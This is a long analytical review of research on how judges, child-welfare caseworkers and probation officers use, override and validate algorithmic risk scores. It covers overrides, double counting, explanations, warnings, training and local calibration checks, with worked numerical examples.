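*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether even an accurate risk score can lead to worse decisions.

A judge's decision about whether to detain a defendant before trial can be divided into two steps. The judge first estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested before trial, then weighs this risk against other things, such as the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Governments that adopt risk scores generally assume that the score improves the first step and does not change the second. Earlier experiments could not test this assumption. If people who see a score detain more defendants, the score may have raised their estimate of the risk or made them less willing to tolerate the same risk.

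Green and Chen separated these effects in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the American public, who made simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government loans for home improvements. They looked at how likely participants were to detain a defendant at a given level of perceived risk. If a score only improves participants' estimates of risk, those who think a defendant has a 30% risk should detain him equally often whether or not they see a score.

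Participants' predictions became more accurate when they saw a score, but they also weighed risk differently. In the loan decisions, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial decisions, they reacted more sharply to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

A stronger reaction to risk can widen a disparity even when nobody's estimate of the risk changes. Suppose participants believe that defendants in one group have an average risk of 40% and those in another group 30%. If each extra percentage point of perceived risk raises the chance of detention by one point, the groups' detention rates differ by 10 points. If seeing a score increases that effect to 1.2 points, the rates differ by 12.

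The participants were lay people who faced no real defendants, and Green and Chen acknowledge that professionals may behave differently. They argue that judges show many of the same biases, and cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment could not show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or their attitude to it, so the evidence that a score alters how professionals weigh risk remains indirect.

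If seeing a score changes how call workers weigh risk, a worker in a county with accurate scores could follow every one and still investigate too many families. The score estimates how likely a child is to need a placement outside the home, but not how much distress an investigation will cause a family that did nothing wrong. The worker may give that distress too little weight because it has no score. An audit that compared her decisions with the scores would find that she was right to rely on the score each time.

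## When do officers set a score aside, and are they right to?

Suppose a child-protection worker closes a call despite a high risk score. She may have heard from the school that the child now lives with his grandmother, which no database records yet. She may believe the score is high only because the father was once arrested, though the tool does not use arrests. Or she may accept that the risk is high and still think an investigation would do this family more harm than good.

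The county's records would show the same override each time, but only the worker who is wrong about the arrests is mistaken to distrust the score. The one who knows about the grandmother has information the tool lacks, and the one who fears the effects of an investigation may trust the score completely. An agency therefore needs to know why staff override a score, and whether their decisions led to better outcomes than following the score would have.

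### What caseworkers in Douglas County said

Researchers rarely hear officers discuss a score while they are deciding a case. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. In these meetings, teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child maltreatment, spending about 12 minutes on each before assigning it for investigation or closing it. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. This was part of a year-long trial that began in February 2019, according to the developers' web page, *Douglas County Decision Aide* (Centre for Social Data Analytics).

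The tool uses 460 facts from child-welfare and public-benefit records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It displays a score from 1 to 20 next to a chart of the corresponding percentages. The chance was less than 5% for children with a score below 9 and 35% for those with a score of 20. Teams were supposed to form a view from the family's history and the new report, then open the score and consider it before deciding.

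Caseworkers accepted scores that agreed with them and moved on. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range, which one of them called "useless". A team that was undecided about a complicated report saw an 8 and took the score to be inconclusive too. An 8 meant that fewer than one in 20 such children would be removed. The team could have read this off the chart, but Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers never discussed the percentages, only the scores. Caseworkers had better reason to ignore the difference between, say, a 10 and a 12, because the percentages in the middle of the range differed only moderately.

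When a score contradicted them, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. One admitted being surprised by a score but said the scores mostly did not change what they thought. Others said the tool gave too much weight to the past or to problems such as a parent's drinking, or left out circumstances they knew about.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. One team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but reconsidered some cuts of uncertain cause after seeing a score of 16. Another team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

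The tool's developers had trained it on records from the Denver area that excluded Douglas County, but none of the objections that Eiermann and colleagues describe concerned where the tool came from. The people who objected could not have learned of the exclusion from a family's file.

The researchers also tested whether children with higher scores were investigated more often and found no association (each extra point changed the log-odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04). They take this as confirmation that the scores did not lead caseworkers to reconsider. But even teams that never saw a score would tend to investigate high-scoring children more often if they were judging the same risk as the tool. The teams in the study may instead have been deciding whether the new allegation was serious enough to investigate. The estimate is also imprecise. The odds of investigation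 for a child scored at 20 could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to about three times the odds for a child scored at 1.

In the wider trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported in 2025, caseworkers who could see the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues call the tool's effect modest but do not give its size or say whether fewer children came to harm.

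### Does "the tool lacks context" justify an override?

The Douglas County caseworkers were right that the tool lacked context. It used nothing from the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a score of 1. But every score leaves out most of what could be known about a person. A correct risk estimate of 10% is an average over people who differ in unrecorded ways, and a missing fact justifies departing from it only if that fact makes this person's risk higher or lower than 10%.

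Suppose a police tool gives each of 1,000 women a 10% chance of being attacked again within three months, and 100 of them are attacked, as predicted. An officer learns from one woman's sister that the woman's former husband has discovered her new address, and no database records this. Suppose also that the man had discovered the address in 30 of the 100 cases that ended in an attack, but in only 45 of the 900 that did not. Of the 75 women whose address had been discovered, 30 were attacked, or 40%. The officer should therefore raise this woman's risk level, even though the tool's 10% was accurate for the 1,000 women as a group.

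Suppose instead she learns that the couple used to argue about money. The tool does not use this fact either, but it is true of 60 of the 100 women who are attacked and 495 of the 900 who are not. The risk for women with such a history is 60 in 555, or about 11%. It is still true that the tool lacks context, but the missing fact gives her almost no reason to change the score.

An officer on duty won't have these counts, but she can still ask whether the fact is much more common among people who have the outcome than among those who don't, and whether the tool already uses it. The fact must also be relevant to the outcome and period the tool predicts. For example, a father's promise to collect his daughter from school tomorrow may resolve tonight's concern without changing the chance that she will be removed from home within two years.

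Some objections in Douglas County pass this test better than others. One team thought a score was inflated because it reflected earlier allegations against a biological parent, when the child was staying overnight with a new step-parent. If the tool had counted those allegations, the living arrangements were a good reason to doubt their relevance. Another team closed a case with a score of 19 because the family's problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. But the tool uses only past records to score every child. Unless this family's problems were older or better resolved than those of other families scored at 19, the team had no reason to think the child was safer than other children with that score.

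### Counting the same fact twice

An officer double counts when she adjusts a score for something that has already raised or lowered it. Suppose the authorities eventually remove 10% of the children reported in a county, or odds of 1/9. One family has a long history of reports, which triples the odds to 1/3, so the tool gives the child a 25% chance of removal. A caseworker sees the 25%, finds the earlier reports in the file and concludes that the risk must be higher. Her reasoning seems sensible, but if she triples the odds again, they become 1, or a 50% chance, which is twice the correct risk.

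This mistake is easy to make because the officer usually reads the same records as the tool. According to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, caseworkers could in principle find all the information used in a similar child-protection score themselves by exploring the family's history. The facts that stand out to them, such as a long list of earlier reports, often carry weight in the score too.

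An officer can partly double count a fact even when the tool does not use it. The Douglas County tool leaves out parents' criminal records. But if a mother's drinking led both to a conviction for drunk driving and to most of the earlier reports about her children, those reports have already raised the score. The conviction then adds much less information about risk than it would for a family nobody had reported before.

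The opposite mistake is to leave out a fact on the assumption that the score already includes it. Douglas County caseworkers often assumed that the tool used parents' criminal records. One of them explained a probably low score by noting that the family's only record was a drunk-driving charge, which the tool could not have used. A caseworker who believes this might leave a father's assault conviction out of her assessment. The conviction would then affect neither the score nor her assessment, even though she and her agency knew about it.

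### When preventing the outcome is not the only aim

Virginia's judges departed from a risk score for reasons that probably had little to do with doubting it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a score that the state introduced in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. It predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The state set the cut-off to recommend roughly the lowest-risk quarter of these defendants for diversion, meaning probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence, but judges could disregard the recommendation.

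The tool's recommendations for diversion affected sentences. Defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than otherwise similar defendants who narrowly missed the cutoff. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion, and they diverted 16% of the defendants the tool had not recommended. Prosecutors shared in many of these decisions, because most cases ended in a guilty plea.

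Judges were especially lenient with young defendants. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, more than the 9 added by five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 percentage points.

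American courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the grounds that young people are more impulsive and less to blame for what they do. A judge who reasons this way uses age to decide how much punishment a defendant deserves, not to predict reoffending. The judge therefore isn't double counting, even though the score already includes age. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the judges' departures "suggestive of alternative objectives".

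The researchers also looked for signs that judges departed from the score because they could assess risk better than it could. They built a second prediction from the recorded facts, but it did not help explain whom the judges diverted. This is only weak evidence that the judges were no better at assessing risk, because the second prediction could not include anything the judges learned in the courtroom.

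Judges' reluctance to lock up young people probably limited the score's effect on reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, and they attribute this partly to that reluctance. The score may have had little effect even without it, since their own best predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

An override can be unfair even when the judge has a different aim from the tool's, such as mercy. Among defendants whom the tool did not recommend for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence.

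Officers may set a score aside because acting on it would cause some other harm. A probation officer may keep a man with a high score on light supervision because weekly appointments would make him lose his job, and a child-protection worker may avoid an investigation because it would frighten a mother away from the clinic treating her. Whether they are right depends on how much the job or the treatment matters compared with the predicted harm, and a more accurate score would not settle that.

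### Discretion and blame

Some professionals would be reluctant to use a score even if it were proved accurate. An analytics lead at a tax agency told Veale and colleagues that people tend to lose faith in a model when it leaves out the risk indicators they prefer, even without looking at its performance. Professionals may also object to handing over a judgement they regard as their own. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, 38% said they relied primarily on judicial experience. Another judge, asked about the tool, said, "I also don't go to psychics." He may have doubted the score's accuracy or resented being offered one, and an agency would need to know which before trying to change his mind.

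Eiermann and colleagues did not find such resistance in Douglas County, though they had expected that they might because earlier research had found it in police forces and courts. Caseworkers opened the scores as the procedure required and did not treat the tool as a threat to their authority. The researchers suggest that the tool may have been too new, or the caseworkers' position too weak, for open resistance. Caseworkers probably also had less reason to resist because the scores were not binding. The teams kept their own decisions in almost every case, so they had lost very little discretion.

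Fear of blame can instead make people follow a recommendation more closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The rate at which defendants broke their release conditions changed little. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, so they were presumably not responding to new information about the algorithm's accuracy.

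A lenient recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the possible consequences for the judge, who can point to the advice if a released defendant commits a crime. An agency that wants officers to depart from scores when they have good reason may therefore need to protect those who do.

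### Do overrides improve on the score?

To judge an override, researchers have to compare it with what would have happened if the officer had followed the score. Suppose a bail judge releases 20 defendants whom an algorithm would have detained, and detains 20 whom it would have released. Eight of the 20 he released miss court or commit a crime. If three of the 20 he detained would have done so, his overrides led to five more failures than following the algorithm would have, with the same number of people in jail. But researchers cannot observe what the detained defendants would have done if released.

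*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops statistical methods for estimating such missing outcomes and applies them to bail decisions in an American city. It finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges chose which cases to override no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

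The 90% is a share of judges, not overrides, so many individual overrides by the weaker judges may have been right. The comparison also measures judges only by how well they prevent misconduct before trial. If a judge released a high-risk woman because she was caring for a baby, and she then missed court, the case would count against his accuracy even if he had judged the risk correctly and thought it worth taking. The Virginia results make it likely that some judges think this way. Still, a judge like those in this city will usually be wrong to believe that he can spot the algorithm's mistakes.

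The 44% in Virginia and the 90% in this study both come from judges, so neither is an estimate for police, probation or child protection. A judge sentences partly to punish, and a bail judge may see a defendant for only a few minutes. A probation officer may know the same man for a year, so she has more chances to learn something that the score leaves out. But it is just as hard for her to find out whether her overrides were right, and her confidence in her own judgement is no better a guide to their quality. If officers vary as widely as judges do, an agency's average could hide a few whose overrides are valuable and many whose overrides make decisions worse.

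Experience alone may not show whether an officer is right to set a score aside. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior staff who had made decisions before the tool arrived. The senior staff may have known better when to depart from a score, or they may have been more attached to their old habits.

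The most encouraging evidence for human judgement comes from a child-protection trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which randomly varied whether caseworkers could see a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Injuries to children fell by 29% when they could see it. With the score visible, caseworkers looked more carefully at other information, rather than just following the score, and directed investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, whatever their scores. Simulations also suggested that caseworkers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The score may help by summarising the family's history, so the team can pay more attention to the new allegation. If so, a tool that ignores the new report can still be useful, provided that caseworkers know about the omission.

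*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals and gave the score to supervisors. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment also fell. The placements themselves could explain some of that fall, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that teachers or neighbours would report.

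It is unclear why the score changed so little in Douglas County by comparison. The tools, the people who saw the scores and the measured outcomes all differed. The design of the trial may also have hidden part of the effect. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that people who have used an algorithm may decide differently even when they cannot see its advice. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. If the same Douglas County caseworkers sometimes saw scores and sometimes did not, they may have learned from the scores to look harder at certain family histories, even in meetings without scores. Decisions in those meetings would then have improved too, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect.

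## Can users tell when a score does not fit the case, and do explanations, warnings or training help?

An officer who sets a score aside usually points to something about the person, such as an address missing from the tool's data. Sometimes she also has to judge whether the score is generally right and whether it is likely to be right about someone like this person. In experiments, people do badly at both. Most remedies researchers have tried changed how much people trusted a tool, or how useful they found it, more than how well they used it.

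### Judging a score unaided

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), asked online workers to predict risk with the help of a score. For one task, they built the score from the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial, about 30% of whom then missed court or were arrested again. The score used age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and failures to appear. A second task concerned loans. In both tasks, they varied how they presented the score and how participants worked with it.

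In almost every version of the experiment, participants predicted better with the risk score than without it. But in no version could they tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also responded to it in racially biased ways.

People can benefit from a score without knowing when to trust it. A participant might move every estimate halfway towards the score. If she would have guessed 60% and the score correctly gives 30%, she ends at 45% and has halved her error. In a county where 60% was the right answer, the same habit would move her from the right answer to 45%. The habit works as long as the score is better than her own guesses, but it doesn't help her notice when that stops being true. Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that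 people with little feedback tend to judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

### Defendants the model had never seen

Most experiments cannot show what happens when a score stops fitting, because researchers test people on a random sample of the same data they used to build the tool. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) deliberately left some kinds of case out of the training data. They trained one model to predict whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release, using only people aged 25 and over. They trained a second to predict reoffending within two years, using only people aged 26 and over, and a third to identify people's professions from online biographies of at least 281 characters. They then tested each model on new cases of the kind it was trained on and on the kind they had left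 out.

For each task they recruited 1,296 American crowd workers, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. For defendants, the workers saw the same seven facts as the model. Some also saw its prediction. The accuracy of the model, and of workers who had no help from it, was:

| Task | Cases | Model alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking pretrial release | Familiar | 68.4% | 60.9% |
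| | Unfamiliar | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | Familiar | 65.5% | 60.0% |
| | Unfamiliar | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | Familiar | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| | Unfamiliar | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Half of the defendants in the tests had the outcome, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pretrial model was therefore somewhat useful for older defendants and almost useless for young ones.

Workers in the two defendant tasks agreed with the model roughly 10 percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. Agreement also dropped among workers who never saw a prediction, whose own views of young defendants differed more from the model's. This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' suggestion that people seem to recognise that the model is more likely to be wrong about young defendants. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that did see the predictions showed no significant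 drop.

Workers also did not clearly pick out the model's mistakes. In the pretrial task, they were less likely to agree with a wrong prediction when the defendant was young, but every group that had some help or training from the model was also less likely to agree with a right one. Three of the six groups agreed significantly more often with right predictions about young defendants than with wrong ones, but only one of those three could see the predictions. Workers who saw the model's predictions repeated its mistakes about young defendants more often than workers who had no help.

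With the biographies, workers instead agreed with the model slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar ones, by less than 4 points. The researchers think workers may have relied on the model because the short texts gave them too little information. If officers behave the same way, they will rely on a score most when the file gives both them and the model little information.

### Explanations

An explanation should correct a false belief about how a tool reached its result. If an officer sees that a man's score is high because it counts someone else's arrest, she can reject the score. But an accurate explanation describes the calculation, which is the same wherever people use the tool. The points for unemployment would look just as sensible in a county whose main employer had closed, and only someone who knew where the weights came from would see that they did not fit there.

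Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation. The simpler one used colour to show which facts had pushed the prediction up or down. The interactive one also let workers change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed. Workers with the interactive version were no more accurate than those with the simpler one, and no better at rejecting the model's mistakes, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. In the defendant tasks, however, they rated the model's help as more useful.

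The interactive version may also have drawn workers' attention to the wrong facts. In the pretrial task, workers who had used it were more likely to say that age and type of offence had influenced them most, and less likely to name earlier convictions, which were more closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex.

When 15 people tried an early version while thinking aloud, they tended to reject predictions whose reasons clashed with their intuition. One asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would *not* break the terms of release. The researchers suggest that people may restrain themselves after a serious charge because another mistake could have grave consequences. Explanations encourage readers to judge whether a reason is plausible, so readers may reject an odd reason that is statistically sound or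 accept a sensible one that is out of date.

In the Dutch predictive-policing study, Mehrotra and colleagues gave much more detailed explanations. Participants chose among possible crime hotspots with the help of an AI assistant. One group saw only the assistant's choice. The others also saw an explanation as text, as a picture or as both. The explanation included the assistant's confidence, the percentage each factor contributed, a similar earlier case and an acknowledgement of possible unknowns. To imitate real police work, participants also had notes from an officer's diary and from the intelligence department.

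No form of explanation produced the right level of trust in either the 180 lay participants or the 12 retired officers. Explanations that combined text and a picture raised the officers' stated trust but did not improve their decisions. Participants often showed confirmation bias, favouring information that fit what they already believed.

The study spread 12 officers over four groups, so only about three can have seen each version, and it could easily have missed a real benefit for police. The result from the lay participants is firmer, but they had no experience of such systems. In the escape-route experiment by Selten and colleagues, serving Dutch officers did not clearly trust recommendations more when they came with reasons. This is consistent with the other findings, but it does not establish whether reasons improve decisions.

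Explanations sometimes help. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people more often trusted an AI agent appropriately when it disclosed possible biases in its data or algorithms. Such a disclosure is closer to what an officer needs than a list of the factors behind a score, because it gives her a reason to ask whether the data suit her own cases.

### How a tool can be confident about the wrong people

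A confidence figure should tell the officer which scores to doubt. Many tools derive it from the prediction itself, so that a prediction near 0% or 100% counts as confident and one near 50% as unsure. An invented score with a single input shows what can go wrong:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2 + 0.5 × (number of earlier arrests)

A person with two earlier arrests has a predicted risk of 27%, and a person with six has 73%. Suppose nobody in the developers' data had more than six arrests, and a homeless man in another county has 12, all for sleeping in the bus station. The formula gives him 98%, its most confident prediction, although its developers never studied anyone like him.

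Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Harris, Capiola and colleagues explain in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025) that conventional models work as if their training data covered every category that will ever appear. Such a model cannot output "none of these", so it assigns an unfamiliar picture to a familiar category with high confidence.

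Developers can instead measure how much a case's recorded facts differ from those in the training data. The man with 12 arrests would stand out by that measure. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) showed that health models failed on unfamiliar data, and that methods of this kind could tell familiar data sets from unfamiliar ones with high accuracy.

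But such a method compares only the facts that go into the score. It would not flag a county where the files look familiar but police make fewer arrests, and it would have missed the psychosis that OxRec did not take into account. It can flag a new kind of person, but detecting that the same facts now go with a different risk requires outcomes from the new place, which local validation would supply.

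People pay attention to confidence figures, though not reliably. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's confidence level significantly affected how far lay people believed its predictions. In the health study, participants considered low-confidence results less trustworthy and were less willing to base medical decisions on them.

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports less encouraging results from an experiment in which people used a machine-learning system to help them compare the sizes of large crowds and identify similar-looking animals. They trusted its wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right by themselves, and even when they had information that its confidence was low. The experiment tested four types of information about the system, and all four increased people's trust in its recommendations. An agency that adds a panel of technical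 details to make officers more careful could instead make them trust the score more.

### Warnings and withheld scores

Harris and colleagues tested warnings on 130 online participants, who had 18 seconds to check a model's labels for each set of 15 animal pictures. The model mislabelled five pictures in each set and marked each mistake with a yellow border to show low confidence. For half of the participants, the mislabelled pictures were all of cats and dogs, which the model had learned to classify, while for the rest they were of other small mammals, such as squirrels, which it had not. The instructions explained that the model could not classify animals other than cats and dogs.

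Participants whose model had trouble with unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of how it worked at 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.85 in the other group. They were also slightly faster, but corrected slightly fewer of the five mistakes, 4.25 on average compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent because the model marked everything unfamiliar for them, but add that the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally willing to rely on the model.

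Every participant saw warnings, so the experiment does not measure how much a warning helps. The researchers cite their own earlier work, in which people performed better with models that sometimes showed low confidence than with models that always showed high confidence. In the new experiment, however, many participants also checked the unmarked pictures, and one said that having to check everything defeated the purpose of the algorithm.

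The yellow borders marked every mistake, and anyone can tell a squirrel from a cat. A probation officer would be in a much worse position. If an office had 1,000 clients, and 20 of them were unlike anyone in the developers' data, a detector that flagged 16 of those 20 and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980 would produce 65 warnings. Only about one in four would be right, and officers might soon click past the warnings. Officers who are used to warnings may also trust the scores of the four clients the detector missed, because no warning appeared.

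A developer can also program the tool to give no score for unfamiliar cases, which would remove the number that draws people towards the tool's mistakes. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, workers who had no help made fewer of the same mistakes as the model about young defendants. But they were no more accurate overall, presumably because they also missed its correct predictions. Withholding a weak score improves decisions only if the officer has something better to use. The crowd workers had only the same seven facts, whereas a probation officer who has interviewed the defendant and phoned his employer may have much more information.

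### Accuracy figures and "one in five"

An accuracy figure should correct an officer's general opinion of a tool if that opinion is too high or too low. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found in large randomised experiments that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed could affect lay people's trust. The researchers measured trust by asking participants about it and by recording how often they changed their predictions to match the model's.

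People do not always respond sensibly to information about an algorithm's accuracy. Green and Chen cite experiments in which people relied on algorithms they had heard were inaccurate, and trusted supposedly accurate ones that gave random information.

An accurate error rate can also mislead users, even in the place where developers measured it. *A Balancing Act*, an unpublished draft by Echeverry, describes an online experiment with 225 people who said they had training or experience in social work or a related field. They played call workers using an imitation of the Allegheny tool. They read that the tool was wrong 5.5% of the time, then saw a case with a risk score of 57.5 out of 100. If that score were a correct probability, about 42 in every 100 children with the same score would not have the outcome. A tool could still be wrong only 5.5% of the time overall if most children had a risk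 close to zero. A call worker who applied the 5.5% to this child would be far too sure of the result.

Echeverry compared four ways of displaying the risk. Participants saw either a dial or an icon array, which is a grid of small symbols in which the coloured ones show how many people are affected. Each came with either a verbal label or a percentage. Participants then classified the case as low, medium or high risk, and their average answer was practically the same for all four displays. Those who saw a percentage rated the tool as more useful, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.8 or 3.9, but the groups did not differ significantly on any of the other questions. Every participant judged the same ambiguous case, so the experiment could not show whether any display helps people to reject a wrong score. Echeverry also warns that the payment may have led some participants to misreport their background.

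A tool can also give the risk as a natural frequency, "1 in 5" instead of 20%, which worked best for the managers in Veale and colleagues' collision example. This should help an officer who thinks "high risk" means "will probably happen", but "1 in 5" is just as wrong as 20% if the true local figure is 1 in 10.

The wording could be more informative if it named the people counted. From "Of 100 Swedish prisoners with these characteristics, 35 reoffended", a Dutch probation officer would learn where her figure came from, which she could not learn from "35%". Echeverry's displays included no such wording, so they don't show whether it would change a decision.

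### Training on what the tool cannot see

Training could correct mistaken ideas about what goes into a score, such as the Douglas County caseworkers' belief that their tool used parents' criminal records. Liu and colleagues gave five of their six groups a short course of this kind, in which workers went through five or six examples, learned the true outcome of each and took a quiz on which facts had raised or lowered the prediction. These groups did not go on to predict more accurately in either defendant task than workers who had seen only two examples and had no help from the model. But the median worker finished the whole session in under ten minutes, so the result is poor evidence against a proper course, although some agencies may offer their staff little more than that.

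Judging whether training works is harder in probation or child protection than in an experiment. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Towards Critical Use* that researchers usually compare each decision with a correct answer that reflects both the tool's prediction target and the person's goal. In social work and criminal justice there is often no such answer. Suppose a tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and a call worker sends help to a family whose child was never going to be removed. Her decision counts as a mistake when measured against the tool's outcome, even though the family may have badly needed the help.

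Kawakami and colleagues instead propose training for "critical use", in which people learn to consider a prediction alongside what they know themselves. An instructor can check the same day whether a trainee looked for facts the tool lacks and asked whether they mattered, without waiting two years to learn what happened to the child.

Experienced staff seem to learn some of this on the job. In an earlier study of child-welfare workers, Kawakami et al. (2022) found that workers' reliance on a tool depended partly on how they compared its abilities and limits with their own, and partly on how aware they were that it predicted something other than what they were trying to decide. Organisational pressure also affected their reliance, and training call workers would not change that pressure.

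Trainers also have to give information that is specific enough to act on. A probation officer who is told that "OxRec assumes that nobody has a psychosis" knows which clients' scores to question and in which direction they are wrong. If she is told only that "OxRec was built on Swedish prisoners", which is also true, she has good reason to be cautious but doesn't know whether to raise a score or lower it. She might start to distrust every score equally.

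### From crowd workers to officers

Nearly all of these participants were lay people recruited online, and Green and Chen warn that such results do not directly show what judges or other practitioners do. The experiments could understate how well practitioners catch a model's mistakes. Crowd workers who see only the same seven facts as the model have nothing else to check it against, whereas Allegheny's call workers could listen to the caller and open the family's records.

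In other ways the experiments were easier than the job. The workers in Liu and colleagues' study learned the true outcome of each practice case straight away, and nobody would blame them later for releasing the wrong person.

Officers may also make the opposite mistake from crowd workers and trust a score too little. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research in which experts examined explanations more critically and sometimes trusted a system too little, while lay people tended to rely on it too much. An explanation that persuades a crowd worker to accept a bad score could therefore lead an experienced officer to reject a good one because she disagrees with one of the listed reasons. A warning designed to make crowd workers more cautious could make her even more likely to reject good scores.

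## What should an organisation check before it asks officers to rely on a score?

Suppose ten probation officers each supervise 20 people whom a score puts at a 30% risk of arrest within a year, but the true local rate is 18%. An officer who sees four arrests among her 20 clients instead of the expected six may well put the difference down to chance. Her employer can count the arrests among all 200 people. If it finds 36 instead of the expected 60, chance is a very poor explanation, because so few arrests would occur less than once in a thousand times if the score were correct.

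An officer cannot find a mistake in a formula she has never seen. The developer knows the formula and the data behind it, and the employer has the data on local outcomes, so they have to share the work of local validation.

### Writing down the decision first

The agency should first write down which decision the score will inform, which outcome it has to predict, over what period, and for whom. This statement should be specific enough to test, such as "Officers will use the score to choose between monthly and weekly visits for adults starting probation, and it should predict a new arrest within 12 months", rather than "Officers will use the score to manage risk". The agency should also decide in advance how poor a result would lead it to reject the score, because people who have spent a year buying a tool will be tempted to accept any result.

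*RUDI* (Sayer, Polajnar and Spence, 2025), a guide developed with two English police forces for building predictive tools, recommends putting such decisions into a business case, along with the uses for which the tool is unsuitable. It gives the example of the Strategic Subjects List, which American police introduced to find people who might benefit from help avoiding gun violence. An evaluation found that people on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting, which suggests that police were using it to decide whom to watch. Evidence that the list was good at finding people to help would not have justified using it this way.

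### Collecting old cases and recalculating some scores

Next, an analyst needs past local cases whose outcomes are known. An agency testing a 12-month score in late 2026 could use the people who started probation there in 2023 or 2024. It should include all of them, because the cases that staff remember are unusual.

The analyst has to score these people on the facts as they stood on the day of the assessment. If she uses today's files, the record of a man arrested in his third month on probation will include that arrest. His score will then appear to predict an arrest that was used to calculate it.

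She must also decide what to do about people who spent part of the year in prison for something else, or who moved to another state. If she counts them as having gone the whole year without an arrest, the local arrest rate will look too low. Methods such as Cox regression can deal with this by counting only the time when each person could have had a recorded arrest.

Before comparing scores with outcomes, the organisation should calculate some by hand from the published formula, using files that are as varied as possible, and check that the software gives the same results. Recalculating the scores of one person who had been detained and one who had not would probably have revealed that OxRec's formulas were swapped. The organisation can also change one fact at a time in a test file and check whether the score changes by the amount the published weight implies. A tool with 13 inputs needs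 only 13 of these small tests.

If the supplier keeps the formula secret, nobody at the agency can do this. Zilka and colleagues recommend that police contracts require suppliers to disclose how a tool works, which data it uses and how well it performs.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The analyst then groups people by predicted risk and counts the outcomes in each group. In the example, 36 of the 200 people scored at 30% had a new arrest, or 18%. Another 200 people would have given a slightly different figure, so she needs a range as well:

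standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.027

95% confidence interval = 18% ± 1.96 × 2.7% ≈ 13% to 23%

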